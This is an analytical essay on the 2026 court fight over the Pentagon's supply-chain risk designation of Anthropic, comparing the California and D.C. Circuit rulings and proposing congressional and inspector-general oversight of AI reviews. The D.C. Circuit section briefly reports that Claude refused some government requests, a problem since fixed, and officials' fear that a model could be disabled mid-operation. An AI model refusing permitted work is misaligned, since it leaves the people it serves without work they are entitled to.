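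Her free speech reasoning follows a standard test for retaliation, which requires that the Constitution protect the speech, that the government's response be severe enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech be a substantial reason for the response. Anthropic had argued in public about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government's measures threatened billions of dollars in revenue. As evidence of motive, Hegseth had accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" when he announced the punishment. According to the memorandum behind the designation, the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

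Thirteen days later the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, without deciding whether it was legal. To win a suspension, Anthropic had to show that its losses outweighed the harm to the government, and the D.C. Circuit found in its *Order* (2026) that they did not. The three judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, against having a court manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI during a war. But they agreed to hear the case quickly.

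### The August and September rulings

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government had by then filed its whole record on the public docket, and the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record "slim". The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, dated March 2, three days after the president and Hegseth announced their decisions.

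Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The company submitted evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, can't see what users ask, and can't update a model without replacing it, and that the Pentagon tests each replacement first. The government did not dispute this evidence. Lin also found, contrary to some press accounts, that the two limits on military use existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

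The government's remaining claim was that it could no longer trust the company, but Lin pointed to officials' conduct that was inconsistent with this. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Officials later worked with the company on Mythos.

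Lin held that the designation also failed under section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. A supplier that openly refuses a contract term is not doing that. Because nothing was urgent, the government should have given Anthropic its reasons and a chance to reply before acting. A meeting with the company's engineers could have cleared up the mistake about remote access.

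The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. The judges also cited times when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed the problem. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version after installation. But the majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply changes to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

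On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company said the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold in another appeals court while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit.

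### Why the two courts disagreed

Most of the difference comes from the two laws, but the courts also saw the facts differently.

| | California trial court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the supplier might do | Sabotage or subvert a system, which the judge read as covert acts | "Otherwise manipulate" a product, for any reason |
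| Where the limits on Claude lay | In the military contract | In the model's training |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No; the Pentagon acted reasonably |
| Lack of notice beforehand | Violated the Constitution | Harmless, because the decision would have been the same |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The practical result favours the Pentagon. Anthropic won back the right to deal with civilian agencies and to sell to defence contractors for unrelated work, but contractors still may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

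The D.C. Circuit had a reasonable textual argument, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after using "an adversary" in the earlier law. A buyer may also fairly worry about a supplier whose product sometimes refuses to work. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin's decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

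But the majority's reading has no obvious limit. Petitioners quote it as taking "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Every software company does that to its own product. Officials could now use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body that backed Anthropic in court, also complains about the uncertainty for contractors.

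The ruling on notice is the weakest part of the decision. If a court excuses the lack of a hearing because the secretary would have ignored it, officials have less duty to listen the more firmly they have made up their minds. A hearing would have been useful here because the Pentagon had misunderstood how the product worked.

### What deference leaves open

Judges usually defer to the executive on national security because they know less about threats and cannot undo a mistake in war. But they can accept an official's prediction without also accepting the facts behind it. Lin deferred in this way and still asked for some reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. If the unpredictability of AI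 is enough to justify a restriction, an official could use it to restrict any company's model.

Both courts were reviewing a customer's decisions. American courts give the government more latitude as an employer or buyer than as a regulator of the public. Lin refused to treat the measures as simply purchasing decisions because they reached companies' private dealings with one another. A military body that could block a model's release to the public would be a regulator and would have no contract to rely on. The D.C. Circuit's ruling therefore supports such a body much less than it first appears to.

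Export control decisions are harder to challenge in court, because Congress has exempted most of them from the usual law on agency decisions, the law Lin applied to the designation. A company that got another letter like the June 2026 one would have to rely mainly on the Constitution or argue that officials had plainly exceeded their powers.

The April order also leaves unclear how much the war with Iran affected the outcome. A court that refuses to intervene during a conflict may be more willing to intervene in peacetime, but a supervisor of AI will nearly always have some emergency to cite.

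Courts were reasonably quick when the evidence was public. Anthropic won an injunction 17 days after it sued, though final rulings took until August and September. The case would have been slower and its outcome less certain if the memorandum had been secret. Judges can read classified evidence in private, but then the company can't see it to correct errors. Lin could reject the claim about remote access only because Anthropic had seen and answered it.

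### What Congress did with its notices

Section 3252 requires the secretary, before excluding a supplier, to tell several congressional committees which less drastic measures the department considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that left this out. As far as the public record shows, nobody caught the omission until a judge did nearly six months later, because a company had sued. A duty to notify Congress achieves little unless someone reads the notices and an incomplete one has consequences. The law could let an exclusion take effect only once the committees have a complete notice, with an exception of a few days in an emergency.

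Congress can't give a committee a veto over such a decision, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress must act through a bill that both houses pass and send to the president. But Congress can write a law under which a power expires unless Congress renews it, or refuse to fund a programme whose rules it hasn't seen.

Congressional oversight is patchy because several committees share it. The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon, the intelligence committees oversee the NSA's spying, and others handle export control, NIST and CISA. The AI framework involves all of these agencies, so each committee is likely to see only part of it. Members of Congress sent letters with good questions during much of 2026, but officials can answer letters late or not at all. The July hearing on the Fable order was more effective, because Jeffrey Kessler had to say in public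 that no other department had reviewed the order. Normally only a committee or its chair can issue a subpoena, so the majority party decides how hard to press a president of its own party.

### The annual defence bill

The annual defence authorisation bill is the most reliable way to change the rules, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Even short clauses in it can have large effects. Section 3252 began as a short clause in the bill for 2011, when senators were worried about foreign sabotage of military computers, not an American company's terms of service.

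This year's bill was unfinished in early December. The Washington Sun reported on December 3 that lawmakers were still seeking the president's approval for stricter controls on AI chip exports, which they might add to the bill. Earlier in the year, a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, and a Senate bill also covers incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Congress could add a matching reporting duty for the government. For instance, any official who asked a developer to delay or restrict a model would have to tell the relevant committees within ten days, giving the legal basis and the expected end date. Classified details could go in an annex.

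### What members can learn about secret tests

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, because their office entitles them to see classified material. But in practice the agencies decide what to show them. The law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, but the NSA could argue that testing a company's product is not one. Any law that gives the NSA a role in AI reviews should define this testing as an intelligence activity.

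A member of Congress may learn little from a briefing. Few of the staff who would check the technical claims have the necessary clearance, and members may have only an hour with a document they can't take away. To judge a test of a model's hacking ability, they would need to know how many attempts the model got, what it succeeded at, and whether older models could do the same. A short briefing that reports only a pass or a failure omits these details.

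Members who do learn something alarming can't easily tell anyone. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting a surveillance law. He could not reveal the interpretation, and the public learned of it only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the mass collection of telephone records. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, but a member who used that protection to reveal a secret could lose access to future secrets. The committees could instead have a right to request a public summary by a set deadline, and a named official would have to sign any refusal.

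### Inspectors general

An inspector general works inside an agency, can demand its files, and reports to its head and to Congress. The Pentagon and the NSA each have one. These inspectors are well placed to check whether a tester used an unreleased model for spying, or told software makers about the flaws it found, because outsiders won't see those records.

Inspectors general have limited independence. The defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an investigation that touches on intelligence or war plans, but must then explain this to Congress. A president can also dismiss inspectors general, as the mass dismissal of January 2025 showed. The Government Accountability Office is better protected because it works for Congress, and its October audit of the Pentagon's AI projects found a good deal. However, it has more difficulty getting access to intelligence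 agencies. A law on AI reviews could give it explicit access to the NSA's testing records and require an annual audit, so that audits don't depend on someone requesting them.

### A checklist for judging an arrangement

Most people who have to judge an arrangement will never see its classified part, but they can still look for six things, each of which leaves signs when it fails.

| What to look for | What failure looks like from outside | United States, December 2026 |
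|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Similar models get different treatment and nobody can explain why | Framework unpublished, threshold secret |
| Counts of reviews and refusals | Release dates slip without explanation while officials report no refusals | CAISI has counted its tests, but nobody publishes refusals or delays |
| Reasons held for later release | Officials give conflicting accounts, and no document settles the matter | A letter without technical details in June, and no published reasons in April |
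| Outside reviewers with clearances | The reviewers all depend on the agency, never disagree with it, or see only part of the system | Nobody outside has the job of checking the NSA's decisions |
| A fast appeal | Companies bargain with the office that ruled against them, or win after the product is obsolete | The Pentagon reviewed its own designation and took three months |
| An expiry date | An emergency measure stays in force for years, in the same words | The designation is permanent, and the June letter had no end date |

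Counts are the easiest of these to provide, and they can be informative. Suppose a reviewer assesses 30 models a year, of which one in 20 is dangerous, and catches 70 per cent of the dangerous ones but wrongly objects to 10 per cent of the rest. The reviewer would object to about four models a year, and the chance of objecting to none would be less than 2 per cent. If the official figure were zero, the reviewer would probably be approving models without proper scrutiny or stopping them with phone calls that aren't counted. Figures on how long reviews take would help to show which, because if companies keep releasing models late when every review is reported as on time, someone is probably asking them to wait.

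The government can release the reasons for a decision only if someone recorded them. Historians can judge Truman's 1948 decision on custody of the bomb because someone at the meeting took notes and the government eventually published them. An official making a decision about an AI project could write down the reasons that day, seal them, and give a court the record's cryptographic fingerprint. The record would be released after five years unless a judge extended the date. Expecting the reasons to become public would give the official a motive to have good ones.

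Outside reviewers also need the right to say in public that they disagree, even if they can't say why. They should state in their reports what the agency withheld, so that readers don't mistake a partial review for a full one, as could easily have happened with the Clipper chip.

Someone outside the office that made the decision should hear the appeal. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 30 days to ask the Pentagon to reconsider, and that the department reaffirmed its own decision on June 3. For a hosted model that its developer can withdraw, 14 days would be enough time to hear both sides and rule while the ruling can still make a difference.

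Expiry dates need the most careful drafting, as the patent secrecy orders show. Each renewal should require a new written finding from a more senior official than the last, and the restriction should end after a fixed number of renewals unless Congress extends it. The official who wants to keep a restriction must then justify it, so the company doesn't have to prove that the danger has passed.
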